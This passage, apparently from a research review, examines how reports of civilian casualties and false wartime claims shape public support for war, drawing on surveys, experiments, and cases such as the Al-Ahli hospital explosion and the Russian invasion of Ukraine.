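Other experiments have found Americans willing to accept very large numbers of foreign deaths. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war to Americans in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb to the invasion when it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still preferred it when it was expected to kill two million. In both cases, nearly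 60% said they would approve if the president used the bomb.

An experiment described on the human rights website OpenGlobalRights found a similar tolerance for deliberate killing. Americans chose between a larger and a smaller strike against the Taliban in Afghanistan. Support for the larger strike did not fall when participants were told that it would deliberately hit civilian homes to frighten other villages, and nearly two-thirds still preferred it. Participants were also more willing to choose it when the victims supported the Taliban than when they opposed it.

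According to UMass Amherst, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery concluded from their own research that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians and that the Iran finding was highly misleading. A writer on the academic blog Duck of Minerva criticized how journalists covered a follow-up study about North Korea. The study's title described the results as both reassuring and disturbing, but most of the coverage quoted a passage about the public's willingness to kill enemy civilians.

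The experiments disagree partly because they asked different questions. Sagan and Valentino made people choose between killing foreign civilians and losing 20,000 of their own soldiers, whereas Johns and Davies asked for an opinion on an airstrike that put few soldiers at risk. Even in Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, raising the toll from 100,000 to two million reduced the share who preferred the bomb by about eight points. Americans seem to prefer fewer civilian deaths in both settings, but many will accept a very large number if they believe the alternative would cost American lives. A government that wants to bomb a city may therefore gain more from a false claim about the alternative than from one about the death toll.

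Ordinary polls hide the conflict between supporting airstrikes and worrying about civilian deaths. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned that the strikes might endanger civilians. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has observed that most polls on airstrikes hardly mention civilians, which probably inflates support. Respondents who did want to consider the deaths would have struggled to find an agreed figure. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* cites an estimate by the monitoring group Airwars that airstrikes by the American-led coalition killed between 7,745 and 12,561 civilians in Iraq and Syria from August 2014 to April 2019, while the Pentagon acknowledged 120 civilian deaths for 2018.

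Political ideology also affects how many civilian deaths people accept. PsyPost (2026) describes research in which people on the left and right differed mainly because of their personal moral values, and less because of what they thought their political group expected. The difference persisted in a study that the researchers ran at the start of the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023, when national solidarity was high.

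### Deaths in a country that one's own government supports

Most research on the attacking country's public suggests that support for the war falls as the civilian toll rises. In a country that helps the victims, public support rises instead. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) studied American opinion on aid to Ukraine in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, using a survey repeated over time and four experiments.

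The survey followed 2,020 Americans over six waves and asked which aspect of the war they heard about most often in the news. On average, about 21% named civilian casualties. In the next wave, these people were slightly more likely to agree that the war was a fight for democracy and to approve of American support for Ukraine. The survey could not show whether the attention to civilian deaths or the sympathy for Ukraine came first, so the researchers ran experiments.

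In the first experiment, 1,200 people read an article about the war. One version, with pictures, said that Russian attacks on homes, schools and hospitals had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians. The other discussed the war in general terms. Those who read about the casualties supported American aid 0.24 points more on a seven-point scale. They also approved more of Ukraine's actions and of American involvement abroad. The effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. A fact sheet that described Ukraine as politically and socially similar to the United States had a larger effect, 0.40 points, and the two effects were independent.

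A second experiment, with 800 people from a nationally representative sample, produced a similar increase of 0.18 points. In a third experiment, also with 800 people, one group read that Russia had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, and the other read the same about Ukrainian military personnel. Support for aid was 0.22 points higher among those who read about civilians.

Kraitzman and colleagues attribute the effect to empathy, because people who read about civilian casualties reported more of it, and those who reported more empathy supported Ukraine more strongly. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect. In the second experiment, they asked about aid before empathy, so people may have described their feelings in a way that matched the opinion they had just given. A statistical model in which empathy came first fitted the answers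 better than models with other causal orders, but such a comparison cannot prove the order.

The figure of 100,000 is also uncertain. The United Nations had confirmed far fewer civilian casualties in Ukraine, although it thought the true number was considerably higher. Participants could not check the figure while they answered, and newspaper readers usually cannot either. A report that exaggerated the toll in good faith would probably increase support for aid as much as an accurate one.

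In the last experiment, 300 Americans chose between pairs of invented wars, in each of which an ally of the United States was fighting an adversary. The researchers varied the number of civilian casualties on each side from zero to 100,000. Participants were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose to support an ally with 100,000 civilian casualties than one with none. Detailed accounts of recent attacks on the ally's civilians raised the probability of support by up to about 20 points, and damage to its civilian infrastructure raised it by about 10. Civilian casualties in the adversary's country had no detectable effect.

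Participants had to compare two wars side by side, so they probably paid more attention to the numbers than they would in the news, and the 40 points are not an estimate of a real report's effect. The difference between allies and adversaries still matters for propaganda. Russia has repeatedly accused Ukraine of deliberately attacking Russian civilians. If Americans respond as the participants did, even a true accusation would do little to reduce their support for Ukraine.

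Together with the evidence on the attacker's public, these results mean that one report can push two governments towards confrontation. News of a massacre may make the attacking country's public a little less willing to continue the war, and its opponent's allies more willing to send weapons. In the first experiment on Ukraine, Democrats' support increased most for sending American troops, while Republicans' support increased most for sending weapons and sharing intelligence. If the massacre never happened, the attacking government will see new weapons arrive in response to something it did not do, and may conclude that its opponent's allies were hostile from the start.

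### People living under the attacks

People in a war zone may be killed for saying honestly which side they support, so researchers cannot ask them openly. For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai measured support indirectly. In early 2011 they surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan where the Taliban insurgency was strongest. Interviewers asked about policies such as direct elections to district councils. They told some respondents that foreign forces supported the policy, told others that the Taliban did, and did not tell the rest who supported it. If a policy was less popular among men told that foreign forces backed it than among men told nothing, respondents probably disliked the foreign forces.

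The team then compared men who said one side had harmed them or their families with men who had suffered no harm. Men harmed by the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more, but men harmed by the Taliban did not support the NATO-led force any more than other men did. Lyall, Blair and Imai attribute this difference to group loyalty, since people tend to excuse harm by members of their own community and to see harm by outsiders as typical of outsiders. The harm was not random, so the harmed and unharmed men may have differed in other ways. The results also cover only men in one part of Afghanistan.

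Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) examined violence in Iraq rather than opinions, comparing records of civilian deaths with the locations of insurgent attacks from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in a district tended to increase after coalition forces killed civilians there and decrease after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro argue that civilians controlled how much the insurgents could do because they knew who the fighters were and where the bombs lay, and that they gave the coalition less information after it killed their neighbours and more after the insurgents did.

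In both Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents faced little backlash for harming people in the communities that supported them most. This seems at odds with the average result in Iraq, where people punished both sides for harming civilians. But in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians.

Levy (2023), in *Variation in Individuals' Responses to Violence Against Civilians*, found that when their own side committed an abuse, people tended to think that its leaders were less likely to be responsible and that the abuse had done less harm. They also judged armed groups less severely if the groups governed them well or shared their ideology. Such motivated reasoning can leave people with a false belief about what happened.

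Exposure to wartime violence can affect people's attitudes for years. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025) applied a consistent analysis to the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. People exposed to wartime violence were more hostile towards their former enemies, felt more threatened by them and identified more strongly with their own group. These effects remained when the analysis included only studies with stronger designs, such as those that used a sudden change in who was exposed to violence. Half of the studies measured attitudes at least 11 years after the violence.

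An influential 2016 review of 16 papers found that war often made people more cooperative. Barceló confirmed only part of this. People exposed to violence joined more social groups, but they did not become more trusting, more altruistic or more likely to vote. Barceló found little evidence that violence made them more hostile to groups that had taken no part in the war, so their hostility seems to be aimed at whoever they hold responsible. A false belief about who carried out an attack could therefore make people hostile to the wrong side for years.

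The studies measure different things, from questionnaire answers to numbers of bombs. Most cannot fully separate the effect of violence from the reasons it happened in one place and not another, and only 27.6% of the studies in the meta-analysis had a design that came close to an experiment. The studies also do not separate the effect of experiencing violence from the effect of hearing about it, which would be necessary to estimate the effect of a false report.

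### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023, ten days into the war in Gaza, an explosion killed many people in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry quickly blamed an Israeli airstrike and said at least 500 people had died, a figure it later reduced to 471. News organisations around the world repeated the accusation. Later that evening the Israeli army said that a rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza, had fallen short. The group denied it.

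Protesters and political leaders reacted without waiting for evidence. That night, protesters gathered in cities including Amman, Beirut, Ramallah, Istanbul and Tunis. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, withdrew from a summit planned for the next day with President Joe Biden and the leaders of Jordan and Egypt. Jordan then cancelled the summit.

In the weeks after the explosion, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Israel was not responsible, and estimated that between 100 and 300 people had died. The British, French and Canadian governments concluded that the most likely cause was a rocket from Gaza. These governments were Israel's allies, but Human Rights Watch, which has often accused Israel of war crimes, also found in November 2023 that the explosion had probably come from a type of rocket that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It could not confirm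 the ministry's toll, which it said seemed too high for the damage, and it called for a full investigation because nobody had produced remains of the weapon.

Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disputed the Israeli account that a failed Palestinian rocket hit the hospital. It argued that marks around the crater suggested a projectile had come from the direction of Israeli territory. The *New York Times* found that a widely shared video, which Israeli and American officials had cited as evidence of a failed Palestinian rocket, showed something else, but it did not determine what had hit the hospital. The newspaper's editors also wrote that its first reports had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. On balance, the evidence favours a misfired rocket but does not prove it.

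For the first few hours, most people who formed an opinion about the explosion had little to go on except what they already thought of the two sides. The accusation was plausible because Israeli airstrikes had already killed many civilians in Gaza, but so was Israel's denial, since rockets from Gaza sometimes fall short. The summit had been cancelled before the first detailed assessments appeared.

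It is hard to separate the effect of the hospital explosion on public opinion from that of the bombing as a whole, because reports of other deaths were arriving every day. The Arab Barometer, which polls people across the Middle East and North Africa, was interviewing Tunisians when the war began. Before 7 October 2023, 40% had a favourable view of the United States, Israel's main ally. By the end of the interviews in early November, only about 10% did. Many of those who turned against the United States would probably have done so without the explosion.

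## Who believes false claims in a war, and can they be corrected?

Most of the people who formed an opinion about the Al-Ahli explosion were far from Gaza City and could not check what they heard. The political scientist Daniel Silverman argues that distance from the events largely determines who believes wartime falsehoods. His book *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024) tests this argument in Pakistan, Iraq and Syria.

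### Silverman's argument

People far from the fighting learn about it from the media they follow, which in wartime often favour one side. During Israel's invasion of southern Lebanon in 2006, viewers of Al-Manar, the television channel of the armed group Hezbollah, got a very different account of the war from viewers of the BBC. Distant audiences also lose little by being wrong about, for example, which building a missile hit, so they can accept whichever version fits what they already think of the two sides. People who distrust the United States tend to believe that an American airstrike was indiscriminate, because that matches the motives they think Americans have.

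Residents of the bombed district can see the crater and may know who lived in the house. They also need the truth to decide whether to stay. A family that avoids militants may be safe at home if the aircraft hit only militants, but should leave if the aircraft hit houses at random. Silverman argues that in such places the wish to reach the right answer, which psychologists call an accuracy motive, outweighs motivated reasoning, even among people who hate the attacker.

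The argument requires only that civilians have loyalties in the war and that the media do not all report it accurately. Silverman thinks both conditions hold in every armed conflict. False beliefs should therefore be most common among people who care about a war but do not live in it, such as emigrants from the country or city dwellers during a rural insurgency. *When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death* (Colley 2026) applies this to the war in Ukraine. By the same logic, Russia's government can deceive people in Moscow and St Petersburg more easily than civilians near the front. Ukraine's allies should also worry less about what Ukrainians in the war zone believe than about what Russia's sympathisers elsewhere believe.

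### Evidence from Pakistan, Iraq and Syria

From 2004 the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, mostly in the tribal areas near the Afghan border, where about 2% of the population lived. *Factual Misperceptions in the US Drone Campaign in Pakistan* (Silverman 2024) finds that people across the country thought the strikes were indiscriminate. But three databases that track the strikes by different methods all indicate that most of the dead were not civilians.

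Opinion was different in the tribal areas. In *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Silverman describes Aqil Shah's interviews with 147 residents of North Waziristan, where 71% of the strikes took place. Shah found broad support for the strikes. Residents told other writers with close ties to the region that the strikes hit "sinners" and spared the "innocent".

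Researchers could not run large surveys in the tribal areas at the time, so this evidence comes from interviews with 147 people, which cannot show how common a view was across the region. Support for the strikes also does not mean that residents had accurate beliefs about them. Those who feared the militants might have welcomed the strikes even if they thought many civilians were dying.

Silverman found that beliefs about high civilian casualties were among the strongest predictors of opposition to the strikes. Silverman also notes that people who dislike the United States more readily believe that casualties are high, so part of this relationship must come from opposition shaping beliefs about casualties. In an earlier study, *What Shapes Civilian Beliefs about Violent Events* (2019), Silverman used an experiment in Pakistan to argue that people outside the line of fire base their beliefs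 about an attack mainly on their existing politics, and much less on what happened.

Silverman also credits anger over the drones with protests and riots, the closure of American drone bases and NATO supply routes, and the rise of Imran Khan, who became prime minister in 2018. Exaggerated beliefs about drones were not the only cause. Pakistan closed the supply routes in November 2011 in response to an American airstrike that killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post.

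Researchers were able to run a national survey in Iraq during the war. From 2014 an American-led coalition bombed ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized much of the north and west of the country. Many Iraqis believed that the coalition's main target was the Popular Mobilization Forces, mostly Shia militias that were also fighting ISIS. As Silverman notes, the monitoring group Airwars found only a few dozen credible reports of the coalition hitting friendly forces in more than 10,000 strikes in Iraq. Other false beliefs about the Americans were common. The Week's *Iraqis still think America supports ISIS* cites US State Department data released in 2016, in which about three in ten Iraqis said that the United States backed terrorism in general or ISIS in particular.

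Opinion divided sharply by religious community. In a summer 2016 survey by Kaltenthaler and Dagher (2017), 82% of Sunni Arabs but only 32% of Shia agreed that the coalition was in Iraq to defeat ISIS. The result fits Silverman's argument, because ISIS mainly ruled Sunni areas and most of the bombs fell there. It also fits the simpler explanation that each community believed its own leaders, and Shia militia leaders were hostile to the United States.

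Silverman, Karl Kaltenthaler and Munqith Dagher tested this more directly in *Seeing is disbelieving* (2021) by matching answers from a nationwide survey to Airwars' records of where the strikes had landed. According to Silverman's summary in *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq* (2024), people's politics and news sources both encouraged false beliefs about the coalition. Those who had lived under ISIS, or who lived closer to the strikes, were significantly less likely to believe that the coalition was targeting the militias or that its strikes were helping ISIS.

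Strike records can refute the claim about the militias, but they are a poor guide to how many civilians died. In an investigation they described to Airwars, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited strike sites in three parts of northern Iraq and found that civilian deaths were 31 times as common as the coalition admitted. An Iraqi who assumed that the coalition was hiding civilian deaths was therefore right, whatever the reason.

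In 2016 the political scientist Justin Schon questioned 179 Syrian refugees in Istanbul and Izmir. About 74% said that they had been able to tell rumours from accurate information while they were in Syria. Silverman (2024), in *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*, estimated from a model that a person who had witnessed no violence had about a 60% chance of being confident in this ability, compared with about 90% for a person who had witnessed a battle, a killing, and a beating or torture. The chance also rose with time spent in the war, from about 30% for people who left at the start to about 90% for those who stayed more than five years.

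Some refugees described checking what they heard. One from Aleppo was told there were bodies in a nearby park, did not believe it, but went to look and found them. Another, from Damascus, said that at the beginning nobody could distinguish fact from fiction, but that five years of war had taught everyone how. False reports that President Bashar al-Assad had been killed circulated so often that almost nobody believed them any more.

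These answers measure confidence, as Silverman acknowledges, and confident people can be wrong. Most of the refugees also opposed the government, so they may have rejected its claims out of loyalty as much as judgement. Silverman tentatively concludes that people learn more from seeing violence than from suffering it, because refugees who had witnessed more kinds of violence were more confident, while those who had suffered more kinds were not clearly more confident. But with only 108 people in the analysis, the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that difference.

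Silverman's three cases have different weaknesses. The Iraqi case is the strongest because its data cover both what people believed and how close they were to the bombing. But people were not randomly assigned to live near the strikes, so residents of bombed areas may have differed from other Iraqis in ways the survey did not capture.

### What people near the fighting can still get wrong

Silverman claims only that people near the fighting have more accurate beliefs about what is happening there. They may be no better than anyone else at judging whose cause is just. This helps explain why Afghan men whom the Taliban had harmed did not support the NATO-led force any more than other men did, even though they probably knew who had hurt them.

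Being close to events also does little to help people predict what will happen next. One refugee told Schon of hearing that the government would close the only crossing between western and eastern Aleppo. The refugee, who generally trusted personal observation, did not believe it, but the government then closed the crossing.

Even witnesses cannot see some facts about the present. People at Al-Ahli hospital could see the fire and the dead, but most of them could not have seen who launched the projectile. Silverman makes a similar point, according to Colley. People who suffer from illness or extreme weather still hold false beliefs about vaccines and climate change, possibly because they experience the effects but cannot see the causes. In war, the claims that do most to start the fighting are often about another government's intentions, which people cannot observe just by living near the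 border.

Local knowledge also goes out of date. Colley notes that refugees may become as easy to deceive as anyone else once they lose contact with events at home. Governments can similarly cut their own citizens off from events by censoring soldiers' letters, excluding journalists or shutting down the internet.

### Fear, hostility and rumours

Living in a conflict zone can make people more willing to believe frightening rumours that they cannot check. In *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines that had insurgencies, and found no evidence that education, income, age or gender determined who believed rumours. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, reported that the most important factors were how safe people felt, whether the rumour fitted their existing beliefs and how often they had heard it.

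This seems to contradict Silverman, but the two studies are largely about different claims. Some of the rumours in Thailand and the Philippines were "dread" rumours, which forecast a disaster, for example that the other side is winning and will kill everyone once it takes power. People can't check a forecast like that by going to look. Danger gives them a strong reason to find out whether a particular street is safe, but also a reason to take seriously a warning they can't check. A family that ignores a true warning may die, which is worse than losing its home for a while because it fled from a false one.

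People who believed more rumours were also more likely to think that the conflict could not be resolved. Greenhill and Oppenheim suggest that rumours may therefore make peace harder to reach. But the survey cannot show which came first, and people who have given up on peace may simply find bad news about the enemy more believable. Schon argues in *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (2020) that civilians also find it harder to judge new information when rival leaders compete to define what a war is about, as they did in Syria.

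Hostility has a similar effect to fear. In *Information battleground*, Mazepus, Osmundsen and colleagues (2023) tested how hostility affects belief in false news by showing invented headlines to 1,615 Ukrainians in December 2020, after Russia had occupied Crimea but before its full invasion. One headline said that Russia was testing a COVID-19 vaccine on poor Ukrainian villagers, another that a new Russian law would let employers fire Ukrainian workers, and another that Russian money had gone to gangs who beat up Ukrainians in Kharkiv. A second randomly chosen group read the same headlines about the European Union, and a third read versions in which Tanzania mistreated Congolese people. Participants rated how likely they were to believe and to share each headline.

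Before reading the headlines, participants rated how much they agreed that what is good for Russia is bad for Ukraine. Those who agreed most strongly believed the anti-Russian headlines much more than those who disagreed most strongly, and believed the anti-EU headlines less. Their view of Russia did not affect their belief in the headlines about Tanzania, so hostility to Russia did not make people more gullible in general. The table compares this effect with the effect of identifying strongly as Ukrainian. It shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the people lowest and highest on each measure.

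| | Believing anti-Russian headlines | Believing anti-EU headlines | Sharing anti-Russian headlines | Sharing anti-EU headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Russia's interests as opposed to Ukraine's | +33 | −15 | +23 | −9 |
| Identifying as Ukrainian | +26 | −22 | +14 | −28 |

Mazepus and colleagues conclude that perceived conflict drives belief in false news beyond the effect of national identity. For headlines about Russia, perceived conflict mattered somewhat more than identity. For headlines about the EU, identity mattered more, and the effect of perceived conflict on sharing was too small to distinguish from chance.

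Ukrainians who saw Russia as the stronger country believed the anti-Russian headlines less. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people believe more rumours about an enemy they think is powerful. People who knew more about politics were a little less likely to believe any of the headlines and much less likely to share them.

Only the headlines were randomized, so something else, such as the news people followed, may have caused both their hostility and their belief in false news. The sample also covered only adults under 56 in towns and cities of more than 50,000 people. If hostility does cause belief in false news, a false story about Russia could make people see it as more of an enemy, which would make the next false story easier to believe.

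Distance and hostility help explain why Russia's main justifications for the invasion persuaded few people elsewhere. Becker (2024) of the Technical University of Munich reports that in a survey of 19 countries, mostly in Europe, 23% of people were very or fairly certain that the United States was financing biological weapons in Ukraine, and 14% believed that neo-Nazis controlled the Ukrainian government. Only 9% believed both. These people lived outside the war zone, where Silverman would expect many people to believe false claims, but in most of the countries the government and the main media supported Ukraine. People far from a war rely on their loyalties and their media, which can also lead them to the truth.

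General distrust matters too. In a 2022 COVID States Project survey of Americans, 45% of those who believed at least one false claim about COVID-19 vaccines also believed a false claim about the war in Ukraine, compared with 8% of those who believed no false vaccine claims. Age, education, income and party had little or no effect. Belief in a Russian story about biological weapons may therefore reflect a habit of rejecting official accounts more than views about Russia.

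### Do corrections change people's minds?

For some years researchers feared that corrections might strengthen false beliefs, largely because of experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. They gave Americans a news story about the war in Iraq, and some versions added that American inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had such weapons. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign of this backfire effect. Most people, whatever their politics, moved at least slightly towards the facts.

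Porter and Wood then tested corrections during a war. In late 2022, Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, ran the same kind of experiment simultaneously in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. Participants who read fact-checks of pro-Russian claims were less likely to believe those claims. The combined result for the five countries depended on reductions in false beliefs in Russia and Ukraine. The fact-checks did not change which side people supported.

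The two countries at war produced the clearest gains, although Mazepus and colleagues had expected corrections to remain largely ineffective as long as Russia and the West were in conflict. They may still be right about hostility, which the fact-checks apparently did not reduce. A Russian can learn that a particular story about Ukrainian crimes is false and still support the army, just as Americans who learned how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq barely changed their views on that war.

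False claims can affect opinion on policy, though. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, surveyed Americans on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and again in February 2024. Both times, they randomly varied whether people saw Russia's false justifications for the war and whether they saw fact-checks by American political leaders. Some of the Russian claims reduced support for sanctions against Russia and for military aid to Ukraine. Emotionally powerful claims were the most likely to change people's policy views.

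The two studies together do not show that corrections fail to reverse the effect of lies on opinion, because they asked about different things. Porter and colleagues asked which side people supported, which is usually part of a settled political outlook. Justwan and colleagues asked about sanctions and aid, and an American can stay on Ukraine's side while becoming less willing to pay for its defence. To find out whether corrections work, researchers would have to show the same people a claim and its correction, then ask the same policy questions some weeks later.

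In experiments that Emily Thorson published in 2016, Americans read a false accusation against a politician and then a correction. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the politician than people who had never read the accusation. If accusations against an enemy army work in the same way, people will still feel some of the anger after they stop believing the accusation.

A correction also has to come from someone the audience trusts, and people who think the other side lies on purpose have little reason to accept its fact-checks. For *Mistakenly misinformed or intentionally deceived* (2023), Hameleers, Tulin and colleagues asked 19,037 people in 19 countries about false information on the war in Ukraine in April and May 2022. Respondents thought deliberate manipulation was a more likely cause than a lack of expertise or of access to the war zone. Asked to rate likely sources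 of false information from 1 to 7, they gave Vladimir Putin or his government 5.4 and Volodymyr Zelensky or his government 3.7, but the gap depended on their own country's position on the war.

Propagandists have exploited this by imitating fact-checkers. War on Fakes, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, appeared at the start of the invasion and claimed to expose Ukrainian fabrications. In those weeks, Russian accounts "debunked" some videos that no Ukrainian source seems to have circulated. Genuine fact-checkers inside Russia risked prison under the law against "false information" about the army. The people in Porter's Russian experiment read accurate corrections because researchers showed them, and few Russians would have seen them otherwise. Many people now ask chatbots to check claims, and those answers can also be wrong.

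### Warning people before the lie

Some governments and aid groups try to reach people before a false claim does. The American government tried this on an unusual scale before Russia invaded Ukraine, by publishing intelligence it would normally have kept secret. In December 2021 officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022 the Pentagon said Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade. Two weeks later, at the UN Security Council, Secretary of State Antony Blinken described other pretexts Russia might use, including the invented discovery of a mass grave.

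Many people doubted the warnings. Reporters pressed the State Department for evidence of the staged video and got none, and some recalled the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. French military intelligence thought an invasion was unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. The Russian government denied planning to invade and accused the West of hysteria.

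On 18 February the Russian-backed leaders of two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine released videos ordering civilians to evacuate, supposedly because Ukraine was about to attack. Investigators who were already looking for staged pretexts quickly found metadata showing that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier. Russia invaded six days after the videos were released.

The disclosures did not stop the invasion, and they seem to have had little effect inside Russia. In a Levada poll taken shortly before the invasion, 60% of Russians blamed the United States and NATO for the escalation in eastern Ukraine, and 4% blamed Russia. Elsewhere the warnings probably made the Russian pretexts less believable, but nobody can measure by how much, because the invasion itself discredited Russia's denials a few days later. If Putin had called off the attack because of the publicity, many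 people would have concluded that Washington had lied again, and the warnings would have been what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

Publishing secret intelligence can also spread misinformation. In April 2022 NBC News reported that American officials had warned of a possible Russian chemical attack on weak evidence, partly to deter one. Such a warning may prevent an attack, but if people find out that it was exaggerated, they have less reason to believe the government's next warning.

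Aid groups have tried something more modest where rumours can set neighbours against each other. In Kenya's Tana Delta, fighting between farming and herding communities killed more than 100 people in 2012 and 2013. A Canadian organisation, the Sentinel Project, then set up a service there called Una Hakika ("are you sure?" in Swahili). Residents reported rumours by phone, and staff and volunteers investigated them and sent back their findings. First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, used the project to illustrate how existing tensions and prejudices help rumours spread. In Silverman's terms, the service gave people in one village the local knowledge of people in the next. It is not known whether the service prevented any violence, because nobody compared the delta with similar places without one.

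Silverman proposes that social media companies do something similar for whole wars by giving more prominence to posts from people near the front. Silverman also thinks the United Nations and other peacemakers should publicise what each side has done, since a ceasefire or disarmament may achieve little if the public does not believe it has happened. Colley supports the aim but doubts it would change much, because most people already follow wars through a screen. A company would also have to work out who was really near the front, and people in a town controlled by an armed group may post whatever keeps them safe.

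## Do false claims about an enemy raise support for war?

Experiments show that a false claim about an enemy can raise support for a war, probably because it makes the enemy seem more dangerous. The effect is harder to find outside experiments. False claims helped justify several wars of the last century, but in most of the famous cases leaders had already prepared to use force, and the public had other reasons to back them.

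### Conspiracy theories about the enemy

A conspiracy theory blames events on the secret plan of a hostile group. Leaders often use conspiracy theories to justify wars, as Vladimir Putin did when he said that a Nazi government in Ukraine was committing genocide against its Russian minority. *Conspiracy theories can significantly influence public support for war* (Dolan, 2025) describes five studies in which the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues tested whether such theories change public opinion.

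The researchers first surveyed people in Greece and Slovakia about the war in Ukraine, questioning them twice, two months apart. The first round included 646 Greeks and 900 Slovaks, of whom 513 and 690 answered again. Those who believed at the start that Ukraine and its allies, particularly the United States, were secretly orchestrating aggression were more supportive of the Russian invasion two months later, and less supportive of sanctions and aid to Ukraine, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier views. The researchers also surveyed people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Greece after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, with 1,007 in the first round and 849 in the second. Those who thought the Israeli government had allowed or staged the attack tended to become more supportive of Hamas.

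Something else could explain these results, such as a television channel that promotes both the theory and the war, so the researchers also ran two experiments. In one, 600 Americans read either a conspiratorial account of Ukraine or a neutral historical one, and those who read the conspiratorial account supported Russia's invasion more. The other described a war between two imaginary countries, so that nobody had an opinion about either side beforehand. Among 803 Americans, those who read about a secret plot involving chemical weapons were more willing to support the war and less willing to provide humanitarian aid.

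People who read about the plot also saw the accused country as more threatening, and in the researchers' statistical analysis this sense of threat accounted for the plot's effect on support for war. Tomz and Weeks found something similar when they asked people about attacking a democracy or an autocracy. People saw the democracy as less threatening and were less willing to attack it. But van Prooijen calls the evidence on threat preliminary. The researchers randomly varied whether participants read about the plot, not how threatened they felt, so some may have called the country threatening to justify an opinion they had already formed.

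Van Prooijen's *The Evil Enemy* concludes that conspiracy theories shape attitudes to war. The surveys also showed some influence in the other direction. People who supported the Russian invasion in the first round were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the United States in the second, and people who supported Hamas's attack came to believe more strongly in conspiracy theories about Israel. This pattern was less consistent, but it suggests that some people adopt a theory to justify harm they already approve of.

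None of the participants lived in a country at war. A Greek who approves of the Russian invasion doesn't risk being sent to the front. Van Prooijen acknowledges that Russians and Ukrainians might respond differently.

### Claims of self-defence

A leader who says the enemy is plotting an attack can present a war of conquest as self-defence. Snijder, Gross and De Dreu (2025), in *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, examined 261 war manifestos, public documents in which rulers and governments between 1508 and 1941 explained why they were going to war. They counted whichever state used military force first as the attacker, even if it called the attack preventive. They could classify 237 manifestos, 120 from attackers and 117 from defenders. In these, 81% of the defenders and 64% of the attackers claimed self-defence.

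Attackers made this claim much more often after about 1700. Snijder and colleagues link the change to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. In their view, it recognised that one state may not invade another, so attackers needed a better excuse. The link is hard to prove because the two dates are half a century apart.

The 64% figure does not measure how often attackers lied, because rulers who struck first out of a sincere but mistaken fear of invasion also count as attackers. Some of these rulers may have believed false claims.

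To see whether people can recognise a false claim of self-defence, the researchers took 36 short excerpts from speeches that leaders of 17 countries gave about wars between 1754 and 2008. Half came from attackers and half from defenders. They removed names, dates and places, and paid 252 British residents 30 pence each time they correctly identified a speaker as an attacker or a defender. Each person read 12 excerpts. They also gave the excerpts to ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The table shows how often the participants and the models were right.

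| Reader | Defenders' speeches | Attackers' speeches |
|---|---|---|
| British residents | 69% | 46% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 68% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 89% | 22% |

Random guessing would have identified half of the attackers. ChatGPT-4 did worst because it classified 83% of all speakers as defenders. Both models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Participants supported a leader 1.92 points more, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they thought the leader was defending a country. Whether the leader really was a defender made almost no difference (0.05 points). The first gap is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, and some participants may have liked a speech and then assumed that the speaker was defending a country. Participants also had only the leader's own words to judge by, whereas newspaper readers usually know which army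 crossed the border.

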